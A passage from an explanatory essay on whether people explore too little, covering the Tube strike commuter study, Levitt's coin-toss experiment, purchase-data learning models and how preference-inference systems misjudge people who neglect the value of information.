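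There are reasons to doubt the 40-second estimate. If about 5% of these commuters found a better route and the rest gained nothing, as Larcom and colleagues suppose, each of the 5% must have saved more than 13 minutes a day. That is about a fifth of their travel time, a lot for a regular commuter to have overlooked. More than half of the estimated difference comes from journeys that got slower among people who had kept to their usual stations. The records cover only the time between entering and leaving the network, so someone who gets off a stop early and walks will appear to have saved time even if she reaches work later. But they also omit benefits such as a less crowded train.

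### Could search costs explain it?

Trying a new route takes some planning and may make a person late. A commuter who can return to her old route should try a new one if the cost of trying it, c, is below the expected gain:

c < E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here z is the value of her current route over the time she expects to use it, and x is the unknown value of the new one. The same rule applies to the closed boxes in Scully and Terenin's example.

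Larcom and colleagues assumed that the saving would last four years. They valued it using an earlier finding that 44 minutes less commuting a day is worth about 35% of monthly income in terms of well-being. On these assumptions, a trial is worth about £380, so only commuters who would pay more than that to avoid one unfamiliar journey were right to keep to their usual route. They found it implausible that commuters would pay so much. Even if people discounted the future at 80% a year, a trial would be worth about £100.

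The £380 depends on a generous value for time. Forty seconds a working day adds up to less than twelve hours over four years, so £380 implies more than £30 an hour. Average take-home pay in London was about £26,000 a year, or roughly £14 an hour for full-time work. (The paper calls this income monthly, but £380 follows only if it is annual.) At £14 an hour, a trial would be worth about £150. The comparison based on station closures gives about half the time saving, which would reduce the value to £75. That still seems a lot to pay to avoid one new journey, although a commuter might have to try several before finding a better one. Larcom and colleagues (2017) concluded that search costs "alone" were unlikely to explain the behaviour.

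Mistaken beliefs are harder to rule out. The calculation assumes that commuters' expectations about untried routes matched what the strike revealed, but the Underground map may have misled them. The map shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 metres apart, yet many people take the train between them. Larcom and colleagues measured the distortion around each commuter's stations. In just over half of their comparisons, people whose stations were in areas the map distorted more were less likely to go back to their old journey. People who had been using slower lines also tended to switch more.

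These results suggest that commuters lacked information, but they don't show how much commuters thought they lacked. If the map made a commuter confident that another route was longer, she had little reason to try it. She was wrong about the route, but she did not explore too little given her beliefs. A commuter who knew the map was unreliable should have been unsure about the alternatives, which would have made trying one more valuable.

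A change in circumstances is less likely to explain the average result, because the network was the same after the strike and the comparison group had the same weather and events. Larcom and colleagues also argue that two days are too short to form a new habit. But they have data for only six working days after the strike, and they report that many people were still trying alternatives during that time. One commuter alternated between her old station and a new one before settling on the new one. Others may have gone back to their old journeys after the records ended.

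Later papers that cite *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* study the lasting effects of other disruptions, including German railway strikes and, in a 2025 paper, working from home after COVID-19 lockdowns. Lockdowns are harder to interpret as forced trials because they lasted much longer than two days, and people and employers bought equipment and changed their rules in the meantime. Working from home afterwards therefore differed from the option they had neglected before.

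### Tossing a coin over a job or a relationship

For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) set up a website where people facing a difficult decision, such as whether to leave a job, could toss a coin to decide. In his analysis, heads means making a change and tails means keeping things as they are. He collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people two and six months later. Some participants also named a friend or relative who could report on what they had done.

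People who made a change were happier than people who did not. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, the difference was about one point on a ten-point scale. But the change may not have caused the difference. For example, people with a good job offer may be more likely to quit, and they would have been happier than people without one in any case.

The coin landed at random, so people who got heads and people who got tails should have been alike beforehand. Many ignored the result, but enough followed it for Levitt to estimate the effect of changing:

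effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The estimate applies only to people whose decision the coin altered, and it assumes the coin affected happiness only by altering what people did. Across all decisions, changing had almost no effect on happiness after two months but raised it by about 0.48 points after six. The whole effect came from important decisions, where changing raised happiness after six months by about one standard deviation. For lesser decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, Levitt found no clear effect. The published version (Levitt, 2021) adds that people told to change were more satisfied with their decisions.

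If people who are torn between two options judge them correctly, they should do equally well with either on average. Levitt's participants did better by changing, and he suggests that people may be too cautious about such decisions.

Six months later, 55.8% of people with important decisions had followed the coin toss, so heads made a change only about 12 percentage points more likely than tails. The estimated effect of a change on happiness is the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups divided by about 0.12, which multiplies that difference, and any bias in it, by more than eight.

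Survey responses could bias the results. Levitt had 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six. Of the people whose friend or relative said they had followed the coin, 86% answered the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those reported not to have followed it. Some participants may also have told Levitt what they thought he wanted to hear about their decision or their happiness. He thinks these problems probably exaggerate how many people obeyed the coin, but sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness.

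The participants were also unusual. Most learned of the site through media connected with Freakonomics, the popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male and educated. All of them found their decision difficult and were willing to use a coin toss to help make it, so the study can't show whether people who are content in their jobs should quit.

Even these participants may have been too cautious for reasons other than neglecting the value of information. They might have overestimated how painful a break-up would be, disliked losses, or put off an unpleasant conversation. The delay before the benefit appeared fits information neglect and simpler explanations equally well. Information can bring a loss first and a gain later. If a coin sent the diner to the new restaurant with 5 visits left, she would lose 0.1 of a good meal tonight and gain 0.187 over the following nights. But leaving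 a partner is also painful at first, even for someone who learns nothing from it.

### Restaurant orders and supermarket habits

Customers of a food-delivery service face the diner's problem with far more restaurants to choose from. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) concluded from a large set of orders that people actively try to reduce their uncertainty about restaurants (*Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*). An earlier version of the paper, *Exploration in the wild*, covers 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* appears to use the same data, which it describes as two months of Deliveroo orders from 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities.

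Schulz and colleagues found that customers' choices showed directed exploration, and that how much customers explored depended on the average quality of restaurants in their city. Customers also used the features of restaurants they knew to predict which new ones they would like. A customer who has enjoyed two Thai restaurants can reasonably expect more from a third than from a random restaurant, so she doesn't need to explore thousands of options one by one.

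These findings suggest that people at least sometimes consider what they could learn, but they don't show whether people explore enough. To determine that, researchers would need to know how long each customer expects to keep ordering and what she believes about every restaurant. The data contain only about eight orders per customer, and she may try a new restaurant for variety rather than to learn about it.

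Supermarket purchases by more than 280,000 people over several years show that the longer shoppers had kept buying one product, the less likely they were to try an alternative. They also preferred coupons for alternatives when they had only recently settled on their current product. In laboratory tasks where payoffs change over time, by contrast, people explore more as they become less certain about the options they haven't tried recently, which is what they should do.

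Shoppers might have good reason to behave differently, because most groceries change little from year to year. Someone who has found a coffee she likes has less to learn by trying others. Shoppers with long runs of repeat purchases also tend to be the ones who were more loyal to begin with. Suppose that half of all shoppers switch products on 10% of trips and the other half on 50%, and that these rates never change. The average switching rate is 30%. Among shoppers who have made five repeat purchases without switching, 95% are from the more loyal half, and the average switching rate is 12%. The average would therefore fall as runs got longer, even though nobody had become less willing to explore.

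Buying a product may also make people like it more. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* presents a model in which each choice moves a person's preferences towards what she chose and away from what she rejected. Strong preferences can then develop without any feedback about which option is better. If shoppers' preferences change this way, repeatedly buying a product partly causes the preference that those purchases seem to reveal.

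### How economists estimate learning from purchases

Economists try to separate these possibilities by building a model of a learning consumer and fitting it to purchase records. Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching (2017), in *A Heuristic Approach to Explore*, describe the standard version. A consumer starts with a bell-shaped belief about each brand's quality, with variance σ₀². Each purchase gives her a signal of the true quality, blurred by noise with variance σ_ξ², since one pack may suit her better than another. After N purchases of a brand, the variance of her belief is

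σ_N² = 1 ÷ (1/σ₀² + N/σ_ξ²)

Each purchase makes a shopper more certain of a product's quality, and the early ones teach her the most. Her utility also depends on price and on how much she dislikes risk. Economists see what she bought and what it cost, but not how well each purchase suited her. They look for the starting beliefs, true qualities and other values that would make the observed purchases most probable.

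They must also specify how she chooses. A myopic consumer still updates her beliefs after each purchase. Modelling a fully forward-looking consumer normally requires knowing how much she discounts the future. Her purchases contain little information about this, so researchers usually base the discount rate on market interest rates.

Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching propose a simpler rule, in which a shopper considers how much she would gain if a purchase completely revealed a brand's quality. The information is useful only if it changes her choice, which happens when her current favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up or another brand turns out to be better than the favourite. For the diner, perfect information about the new restaurant is worth 0.08 of a good meal per visit, the same amount she could gain over a very long run. If she adds this once to the 0.5 she expects from the new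 restaurant, she gets 0.58 and stays at the old place. The rule has no discount factor, so she would do the same with 4 visits left or 400. It is much easier to use than the optimal plan, but it can lead to too little exploration.

In one simulation, consumers expected a new brand to be worse than their old one, but it was better. Those who chose myopically accumulated 14.6 units of utility, compared with 17.1 for those who used the simpler rule and 18.0 for those who used a near-optimal index. The usual loss from myopia is smaller, because in other cases the new brand is worse.

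Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching then fitted the models to 1,538 purchases of nappies by 131 American households. They chose households that had probably just had a baby, so most would have been unfamiliar with the brands. About 34% switched brands between their first and second purchases, and about 18% between their tenth and eleventh. This decline suggests learning, but it doesn't show exploration, because myopic consumers would also switch less once they had found a brand that suited them. The researchers therefore had to compare how well the models fitted to detect exploration.

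Both forward-looking models did only slightly better than the myopic one. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, the myopic model had a relative likelihood of 0.135 compared with the simpler rule and 0.06 compared with the index. The data could barely distinguish the rule from the near-optimal index. All three models included a term for brand loyalty, so past purchases could make a repeat purchase more likely for reasons other than learning. The researchers had chosen a product whose buyers they expected to look ahead. The results are modest evidence that parents explore, but they don't show whether parents explore enough.

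*Understanding Managers' Trade-Offs Between Exploration and Exploitation* (Ferecatu and De Bruyn, 2022) suggests the opposite. It studied business decisions through a bandit experiment, in which paid participants spent too long on options that performed badly and gave up more than 30% of potential revenue. These losses resemble those of Hudja and Woods's participants, who also chose inferior-looking options too often. Ferecatu and De Bruyn modelled people as switching between exploring, exploiting and inertia, in which they carry on as before. Participants relied heavily on recent results, and those who were more averse to risk spent more time exploring. Repeated chances to learn and a longer planning horizon seemed to help.

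### Which studies establish under-exploration

The strike study is the strongest evidence that people under-explore in everyday life, because it estimates both the burden of trying a new route and the benefit. It isn't conclusive, because nobody recorded what commuters believed about the routes they had not tried. Levitt's experiment provides reasonable evidence that hesitant people are too cautious about major changes, but not that they neglect information. The delivery orders show that customers explore, and the nappy purchases are weaker evidence of the same, but neither dataset measures how much exploration would be best. The supermarket data show only that people repeat their choices.

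The differences may also reflect how each choice arises. Someone who orders dinner through an app has to pick a restaurant every time and sees the alternatives, while a commuter can repeat yesterday's journey without considering any others. Larcom and colleagues quote the transport researcher Goodwin, who argued in 1977 that travellers do not decide anew each morning how to get to work, and probably reconsider only when something large changes. If he is right, many commuters had not considered whether another route was worth trying until the strike closed their station.

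## What a system infers from an option that was never tried

A commuter who has never thought about other routes leaves the same travel records as one who has considered and rejected them. When a system learns preferences from such records, its assumption about how people explore can affect what it infers more than the behaviour does.

### One evening at the old restaurant

The diner has 10 visits left, and on the first she goes to her usual restaurant, where 60% of meals are good. The system is given that rate and the number of visits left, but not what she expects from the new restaurant. It assigns equal probability to two possibilities.

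She may be open-minded, consider every success rate equally likely and expect 50%, or she may be pessimistic and expect 25%. The pessimist's belief about the success rate θ follows a Beta(1,3) distribution, with density 3(1 − θ)². An open-minded diner would reach this belief after two bad meals, which she could have had from the same chef elsewhere. The system also allows a 5% chance that she picks the other restaurant by mistake.

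Suppose the system assumes that she plans optimally.

1. If she is open-minded, her best plan, worth 6.37 good meals as before, starts at the new restaurant. She would be at the old place only by mistake, which has probability 0.05.
2. If she is pessimistic, a first visit to the new place loses her 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 of a good meal. Even if that visit revealed the exact success rate, it would gain her only ∫ (θ − 0.6) × 3(1 − θ)² dθ, from 0.6 to 1, on each later visit. That is 0.0064, or 0.058 over nine visits. She should stay, so the probability of seeing her at the old place is 0.95.
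3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is pessimistic is now (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Now suppose the system assumes that she ignores the value of information. She then compares 0.6 with either 0.5 or 0.25 and prefers the old place in both cases. The probability of seeing her there is 0.95 whichever belief she holds, so seeing her there leaves the probability of pessimism at 0.5.

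A third system gives each kind of planner a probability of one half, whatever she believes. The probability of seeing her at the old place is then ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.5 if she is open-minded, and still 0.95 if she is pessimistic. The probability that she is pessimistic becomes 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.25) = 0.655.

| How the system thinks she plans | Chance of the old place if open-minded | Chance of the old place if pessimistic | Probability of pessimism afterwards |
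|---|---|---|---|
| Optimally | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Ignoring information | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Half a chance of each | 0.50 | 0.95 | 66% |

The third system also learns about how she plans, raising the probability that she ignores information from 50% to 66%. It now assigns 33% to each of three explanations: she is a pessimist who plans well, a pessimist who ignores information, or an open-minded diner who ignores information. The remaining 2% is the probability that she is an open-minded diner who plans well and made a mistake.

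Watching her for longer widens the disagreement between the systems. An open-minded diner who plans optimally would want to try the new place on any evening with at least 4 visits left. If she eats at the old place on the second evening too, the system that assumes optimal planning raises its probability that she is pessimistic to 99.7%. The third system's probability rises from 65.5% to 66.6%, and more evenings at the old place can never push it above two thirds, because they are evidence against only one of its four explanations, which was already improbable.

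The error appears only when exploring would have been worthwhile. With 3 visits left, even an open-minded diner should keep going to the old restaurant, so a system that assumes optimal planning learns nothing from seeing her there.

The exact figures also depend on the flat 5% error rate. Under Boltzmann choice with α = 10, where larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones, the three answers would be about 98%, 57% and 72%. The system that assumes neglect would then learn a little, because an open-minded diner is more likely than a pessimist to choose the new restaurant by mistake.

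### When the dislike is real

Assuming neglect can also lead a system to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the diner plans well and has had two bad meals from this chef. When she stays away from the new restaurant, a system with a correct model of how she plans would infer a 95% probability that she is pessimistic about it. A system that assumes neglect would stay at 50%, even after seven evenings, because it attributes every refusal to her failure to consider what she might learn. If it had begun with an 80% probability that she was open-minded, perhaps because other customers like the place, it would stay at 80%.

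Acting on that conclusion could leave her worse off. If her pessimism is justified and the system persuades her to try the new place, she can expect 0.25 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.65 good meals instead of 6. What she learned wouldn't help her, because even a good first meal would raise her estimate only to 40%, and she would still do best to go back to the old place.

The system with both planners makes a smaller error in either case, but its estimate of 66% is still too low for a diner who plans well and too high for one who ignores information. Its advantage is that other evidence about how she plans could move that estimate up or down. Her dinners may never supply that evidence, because a person's biases and preferences contain more information than her behaviour does, as Armstrong (2021) argues in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*.

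### Inferring biases and preferences together

The third system is a small case of a method that Evans and colleagues developed for other biases. In their summary, the observer models a range of biases, then infers from behaviour both what a person prefers and which biases, if any, she has.

They modelled people who choose by the Boltzmann rule and may hold false beliefs, for example about which shops are open. These people may also discount hyperbolically, so that an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so a person who discounts this way takes the $100. When the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but on the 30th day she takes the $100 instead.

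People with this fault differ in whether they foresee it. Evans and colleagues call planners Naive if they assume they will later weigh outcomes as they do now. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Sophisticated planners correctly predict how their weighing of outcomes will change. Beth, a Sophisticated planner with tastes similar to Alice's, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The model produces temptation by giving each place one payoff on arrival and another a step later.

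The observer describes a person by a list of unknowns:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

p(s) is what she believes about the world, U is how much she values each outcome, and Y is whether she discounts and, if so, whether she is Naive or Sophisticated. The last two unknowns are the strength of her discounting and her noise parameter. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown an independent uniform prior within limits, divided the possible values into a grid, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every combination given the route. To learn only about preferences, the observer adds up these probabilities over all beliefs and biases.

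If the model gives Alice accurate beliefs and treats the two doughnut shops as identical, the plausible explanations for her route are that she chooses very noisily or that she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's detour similarly suggests that she does not value the café very highly relative to the strength of her discounting, since otherwise she could have walked past the doughnut shop without risk of giving in.

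Temptation therefore makes some routes more informative, because people with different tastes respond to it differently. Neglect of information makes the diner's choice less informative. She goes to the old restaurant whether she is open-minded or pessimistic, so a system that allows for this neglect loses evidence about which she is.

A system can predict a person's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about whether she wants to. Similarly, all three systems predict that the diner will return to the old restaurant tomorrow, but they infer different opinions of the new one.

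### Checking the inferences against human judges

Evans and colleagues made up the routes, so they had no real walker's preferences to check the model's inferences against. Instead, they compared the model's inferences with those of people who saw the same routes, reasoning that people are good at judging one another's preferences in simple everyday settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They then rated four explanations of a new walk on a scale of 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for a route like Alice's and avoiding temptation highest for one like Beth's. Evans and colleagues also offered a wish for variety as an explanation of each route, and a wish to try the noodle shop as an explanation of Beth's.

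In the second experiment, the researchers did not show participants the earlier walks or tell them that the walker knew the area. Participants (31 for one route and 40 for the other) wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories. For both routes, the three leading explanations were the same for the participants and the model. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. Temptation explains these routes only if the walker's tastes fall within a narrow range, which makes it less probable under Bayes' rule.

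No such penalty applies to neglect of information in the diner's case, because a diner who neglects information will choose the old place whenever their expectation of the new one is below 60%. A system that includes neglect among its possible explanations can therefore fit it to almost any refusal, and may mistake a real dislike for neglect.

In the third experiment, 50 people judged the walker who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. This is weak support for the model because the 95% interval, 47% to 61%, includes an even split.

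Agreement with human judges shows that the model's explanations seem natural to people. It doesn't show that the model or the judges are right about real walkers, because the judges might make the same mistakes as the model. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### Planners who look only a short way ahead

None of these simulated walkers neglected information. In the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan (2017) added two kinds of planner whose limited foresight affects how they explore. Evans and Goodman had already studied inference about such planners in a workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* dates that paper to autumn 2015.

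A reward-myopic planner ignores distant rewards and, at every choice, acts as if only C_g choices remained. With C_g = 1, she is the myopic diner who considers only tonight's meal. An open-minded diner with 4,000 dinners ahead of her tries the new place tonight if C_g = 4, but never deliberately tries it if C_g = 3, because she then treats every evening as the third from last.

An update-myopic planner counts all her future rewards but ignores anything she might learn after the next C_m steps. When she plans, she expects to revise her beliefs from what she sees during those steps, and then to make every later choice with the beliefs she has by that point. In reality she goes on learning, so she mispredicts her own later choices.

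With C_m = 1, this is the knowledge-gradient rule that predicted choices best in Zhang and Yu's study. A first meal at the new restaurant would add an average of 0.033 to each later visit. With 10 visits left, the open-minded diner expects to gain 0.3 and lose only 0.1, so she goes tonight.

The two limits have opposite effects on the first evening, so allowing for the wrong one doesn't protect a system from error. A system that allows for update-myopia but not reward-myopia would still expect an open-minded diner to try the new restaurant. If she didn't, it would still be 95% sure that she was pessimistic about it.

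Reward-myopic and update-myopic planners can both do well in bandit problems. *Modeling Agents* simulates a noisy reward-myopic planner with C_g = 1 and α = 10, which chose 100 times between an option that gave a reward of 1.5 a quarter of the time and one that gave a reward of 1 half the time. Its average reward was close to the 0.5 it could have expected had it known which option was better, because the noise in its choices led it to explore. An update-myopic planner scored about as well as an optimal one over ten problems, each five choices long, though ten problems are too few to detect a small difference.

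Update-myopia does more harm when the information is several steps away. In the book's restaurant-search problem, someone in a foreign city can judge a restaurant only by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is. She knows that restaurant A has a quality of 3. Two restaurants farther away are close to each other, one with a quality of 5 and the other 0, but she doesn't know which is which. Each step she walks lowers her utility by only 0.01.

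An optimal planner walks to the distant pair, sees which one is good and eats there. An update-myopic planner with a low bound expects to have stopped learning by the time she arrives, although she would in fact see the difference at once. She imagines choosing between a restaurant worth 5 and one worth 0 without knowing which is which. That choice is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 at restaurant A, so she goes to A or looks into somewhere closer.

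Suppose she settles for A when the detour would have taken ten extra steps. An observer who assumes optimal planning and knows her beliefs has to explain why she gave up a gain of 2. The obvious explanation is that she hates walking, with a disutility of at least 0.2 per step, twenty times the true figure.

In a bandit problem, trying an option once reveals something about it, so a planner with C_m = 1 can see some value in trying each option. Much everyday exploration is more like the search problem. A person may need months of lessons to find out whether she likes playing the cello, so laboratory bandits may understate the harm of limited foresight.

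### Chocolate or a chance of champagne

*Modeling Agents* also shows what an observer can recover by treating the bound as unknown. The full list of unknowns is

θ = (U, α, b₀, k, ν, C)

The new terms are b₀, the person's initial beliefs; ν, which records whether she is Naive or Sophisticated; and C, the bound on her foresight. For simplicity, the observer considers one kind of bound at a time. For each possible θ, the observer computes how the person's beliefs would change with everything she saw, then multiplies the probabilities of her actions, each given her beliefs at the time.

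In the example, one option always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person thinks the probability of champagne is 0.3. The observer knows all this and that champagne is worth 20 to her, but not what chocolate is worth to her. The observer's prior for the value of chocolate gives equal probability to 25 and to each whole number from 0 to 19, with an average of 10.2. The observer sees her choose chocolate first.

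Let c be the value of chocolate and N the number of choices. Always choosing chocolate gives her cN. If she tries the other option first, she gets champagne every time with probability 0.3, and otherwise loses one turn and goes back to chocolate. That plan is worth 0.3 × 20N + 0.7 × (N − 1)c. The two are equal at

c = 6N ÷ (0.3N + 0.7)

With 2 choices, an optimal planner takes chocolate first only if it is worth more than 9.2 to her. With 10 choices, the threshold rises to 16.2 because she could enjoy the champagne for longer if she found it.

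A second observer also allows for reward-myopia, with a 40% chance that the bound is 1, 20% that it is 2, and 10% each for 3, 4, 6 and 10. The book shows the results as graphs, and working through the definitions gives these values:

| Choices ahead | Inferred value of chocolate, assuming optimal planning | Inferred value, allowing for reward-myopia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 15.0 |

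As the horizon grows, the first observer infers a stronger and stronger taste for chocolate. The second attributes more of her behaviour to short-sightedness, and its average estimate of her bound falls from 2.9 to 2.2. Someone who values chocolate at 8 and considers only the next choice would behave exactly this way. The first observer would almost rule out the truth about such a person, while the second would still consider it possible.

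The error is also in a different estimate. In the restaurant example, the system was given her opinion of the old place, so it had to explain her staying by a low opinion of the new one. Here the observer is given her opinion of the untried option and overestimates how much she likes the familiar one. A system given neither opinion would have to divide the error between its two estimates.

In the book's version of the procrastination example, an observer who assumes optimal planning gives a probability of 0.005, with two days left, that the person will do the task at the last minute. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting gives about 0.2. When she does finish on the last day, the first observer has to conclude that she cares about the task after all and behaves extremely erratically. A system that had become nearly certain of a diner's pessimism would have to make a similar revision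 if she first tried the new restaurant on her seventh evening.

### Where people differ from these planners

Earlier experiments contradict several assumptions that these models share. The first is that people who neglect information ignore it completely. Participants in the Horizon Task sought information more when they could use it for longer, so most people give it some weight. With 10 visits left, the information from a first meal at the new restaurant is worth 0.47 of a good meal, and getting it requires giving up 0.1. An open-minded diner would therefore stay away only if she neglected the information severely, since she would go even if she gave it a quarter of its proper weight.

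The third system's 50% probability of complete neglect may therefore be too high. If the system treated every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an open-minded diner would stay away deliberately only if her weight were below 0.21, and the probability of pessimism would be about 80%. If it used the prior over bounds from the chocolate example, a bound of 3 or less would have a 70% chance, and the probability of pessimism would be 58%. All of these priors allow for neglect, and the diner's behaviour is the same in every case.

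These models also assume that people remember everything and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Teodorescu and Erev's participants behaved as if they recalled only a few past results, and Hudja and Woods could describe many of their participants with a running score that kept no record of uncertainty. The remaining errors also aren't random in the way the Boltzmann rule requires, because people repeat their last choice, especially when hurried. If a diner stays at her usual restaurant out of habit, a system with no term for habit has to wrongly attribute her choice to short-sightedness or pessimism.

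Evans and colleagues gave beliefs and biases independent priors, as the third system does. The hot stove effect is a reason to doubt that they are independent, because someone who seldom explores has fewer chances to correct an unlucky first impression. If 70% of diners who ignore information were pessimistic, but only 30% of those who plan well were, the same evening at the old restaurant would raise the probability of pessimism to 75%, compared with 66% under independence.

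A system could try to learn how people plan instead of having a designer specify it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) explores this approach because people may have systematic faults that nobody has thought to list. The method worked for a wider range of simulated people when the system started by assuming they were nearly optimal and then learned how they departed from that. But it needed a trainable, approximate planner, whose inaccuracies outweighed the benefit. The paper adds that a designer who knew the biases would do better to build them in.

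Laboratory experiments could supply some of that knowledge, because the experimenter already knows roughly what participants want. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) likewise infers the bias, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward. Such estimates could replace the arbitrary half chance with a distribution measured across many people. They would be less useful for judging one diner, because a person's score for directed exploration in one of Witte and colleagues' tasks poorly predicted her score in another.

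## Good reasons not to explore, and how to tell them from neglect

A system that allows for the possibility that people neglect to explore can explain almost any refusal to try something new as neglect, even when the refusal is sensible. To prevent this, its designer needs to know what other reasons people have for not exploring, and what each reason would lead them to do if circumstances changed.

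### Sensible reasons to stay put

With 3 visits left, an open-minded diner is right to stay at her usual restaurant, because she has too few dinners to use what she would learn at a new one. With 4 visits left, she should try the new place, unless she already knows enough about it. Suppose friends who share her tastes have told her about eighteen meals there, nine good and nine bad. She still expects a 50% chance of a good meal, but another meal would move her estimate only to 52% or 48%, so she should stay at her usual restaurant. An observer who never heard those conversations sees only that she hasn't tried the new place.

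Friends can also make it right to wait. Without a friend's report, a diner with 4 visits left does better by trying the new restaurant tonight. But if a friend is eating there tonight and will report back, she can expect 2.53 good meals by eating at the old place tonight and deciding tomorrow, and only 2.45 by going to the new one tonight as well, even though she would then know about two meals there instead of one.

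Switching can itself take effort. If finding the new place is as bad for her as losing a tenth of a good meal, the effort outweighs the advantage of switching when she has 4 visits left (0.033) or 5 (0.087). With 10 visits left the advantage is 0.37, so she should still go.

Risk aversion can affect the diner's choice only when she has several visits left. With one visit left, the meal will be either good or bad, so her best choice is the restaurant more likely to serve a good one, however much she dislikes risk. With several visits left, trying the new place makes her total number of good meals more variable, and if she dislikes that, she will want a larger average gain before she tries it.

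Ambiguity aversion can keep her from trying something unknown even on the last night. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) gives an example in which a safe project returns 1 and an unknown project returns either 0 or 2, plus a random shock. The chooser does not know whether the shock averages +0.5 or −0.5, and she plans for the worse case. In the last period, she takes the unknown project only if the chance that it is the good one exceeds 75%, compared with 50% if she knew that the shock averaged zero. In the full model, the more ambiguity averse she is, the surer she must be that the unknown project is good before she tries it. She must be surer still if an expert is supplying free, unambiguous information about it, so free information and ambiguity aversion reinforce each other.

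Finally, working out a plan takes effort. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a person who maximises her expected payoff minus three penalties, for departing from her default way of acting, her default picture of the world and her default way of updating beliefs. With 4 visits left, the best plan gains the diner a thirtieth of a good meal over staying, and finding it took a page of arithmetic, so she may well be right not to bother.

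### When myopic people learn anyway

A person can also do well without exploring on purpose, if her circumstances vary enough to make her try every option. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study choices in which each occasion has a list of features X, such as the weather or who is coming to dinner. Each option has an unknown list of weights β, and its expected payoff is Xᵀβ, the sum of each feature times its weight. A greedy chooser estimates the weights from past results and always takes the option with the highest estimated payoff for the occasion.

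She learns fast enough if there are two options and the occasions satisfy a condition that Bastani and her co-authors call covariate diversity. For some λ₀ above zero and every list of numbers u,

λ_min( E[ XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

Here u can be read as the difference between her current estimates for the two options. The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} then selects the occasions when one option looks at least as good as the other. The matrix XXᵀ, averaged over those occasions, measures how much their features vary, and λ_min is the variation in the direction where they vary least. So the condition requires that, whatever she currently believes, each option looks best on a good share of occasions, and that those occasions differ enough to reveal all of that option's weights.

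Suppose the diner wants fish on half of all evenings (X = +1) and meat on the other half (X = −1), and each restaurant is as far above average at one as it is below average at the other. On fish evenings she goes to the restaurant she thinks is better for fish, and on meat evenings she goes to the other. She therefore visits both about equally often and learns about both, even though she gives no weight to information when she chooses.

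Bastani and colleagues prove that under this condition, and some more routine ones, her total shortfall compared with someone who knew all the weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. No method can make it grow more slowly. The result concerns long runs, so it isn't useful for 4 dinners or 10. The bound on her losses also becomes very loose when occasions vary little, because it has λ₀² in the denominator. With more than two options, or without the condition, a greedy chooser may still learn what she needs, but she may also settle on the wrong option and keep losing at a constant rate. Greedy choice still seems to do well in practice. Bastani and colleagues report that when Bietti and co-authors compared methods on 524 public datasets, a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of exploring ones on more than 400.

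The original diner fails the condition. Every evening is the same for her, so X is always 1, and if she thinks the new place is worse, it looks worse every evening. Even if her cravings varied, she would still fail the condition if one restaurant also had a fixed advantage that counted every night, because the condition must hold for every u, including one that reflects only that advantage. Commuters who make the same journey each morning are in a similar position, which may be why some of them could learn from a strike. Someone whose needs vary from day to day may choose just as myopically and lose almost nothing.

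### What would change her behaviour

These diners all eat at the old restaurant tonight, but they would respond differently to changes.

| Why she stays | More visits left | Usual place gets worse | Reliable information gets cheaper | After a good meal she was forced to have at the new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Goes | Goes while it still looks slightly better | Pays what it is worth over her few visits | Returns |
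| Confident knowledge | Changes little | Goes once it is about as bad as she expects the new place to be | Pays little | Goes back to the old place |
| Free information from friends | Still waits for their reports | Goes without waiting if it is bad enough | Prefers the free reports | Returns |
| One-off cost of switching | Goes once the gain repays the cost | Goes once the gap repays the cost | Buys it to avoid a wasted cost | Returns, having already paid |
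| Risk aversion | Goes, but needs more visits than others | Goes, but later than others | May pay more or less than others | Returns |
| Ambiguity aversion | Goes if the discomfort fades with experience | Goes, but later than others | Pays more than it is worth to others | Returns if the discomfort has faded |
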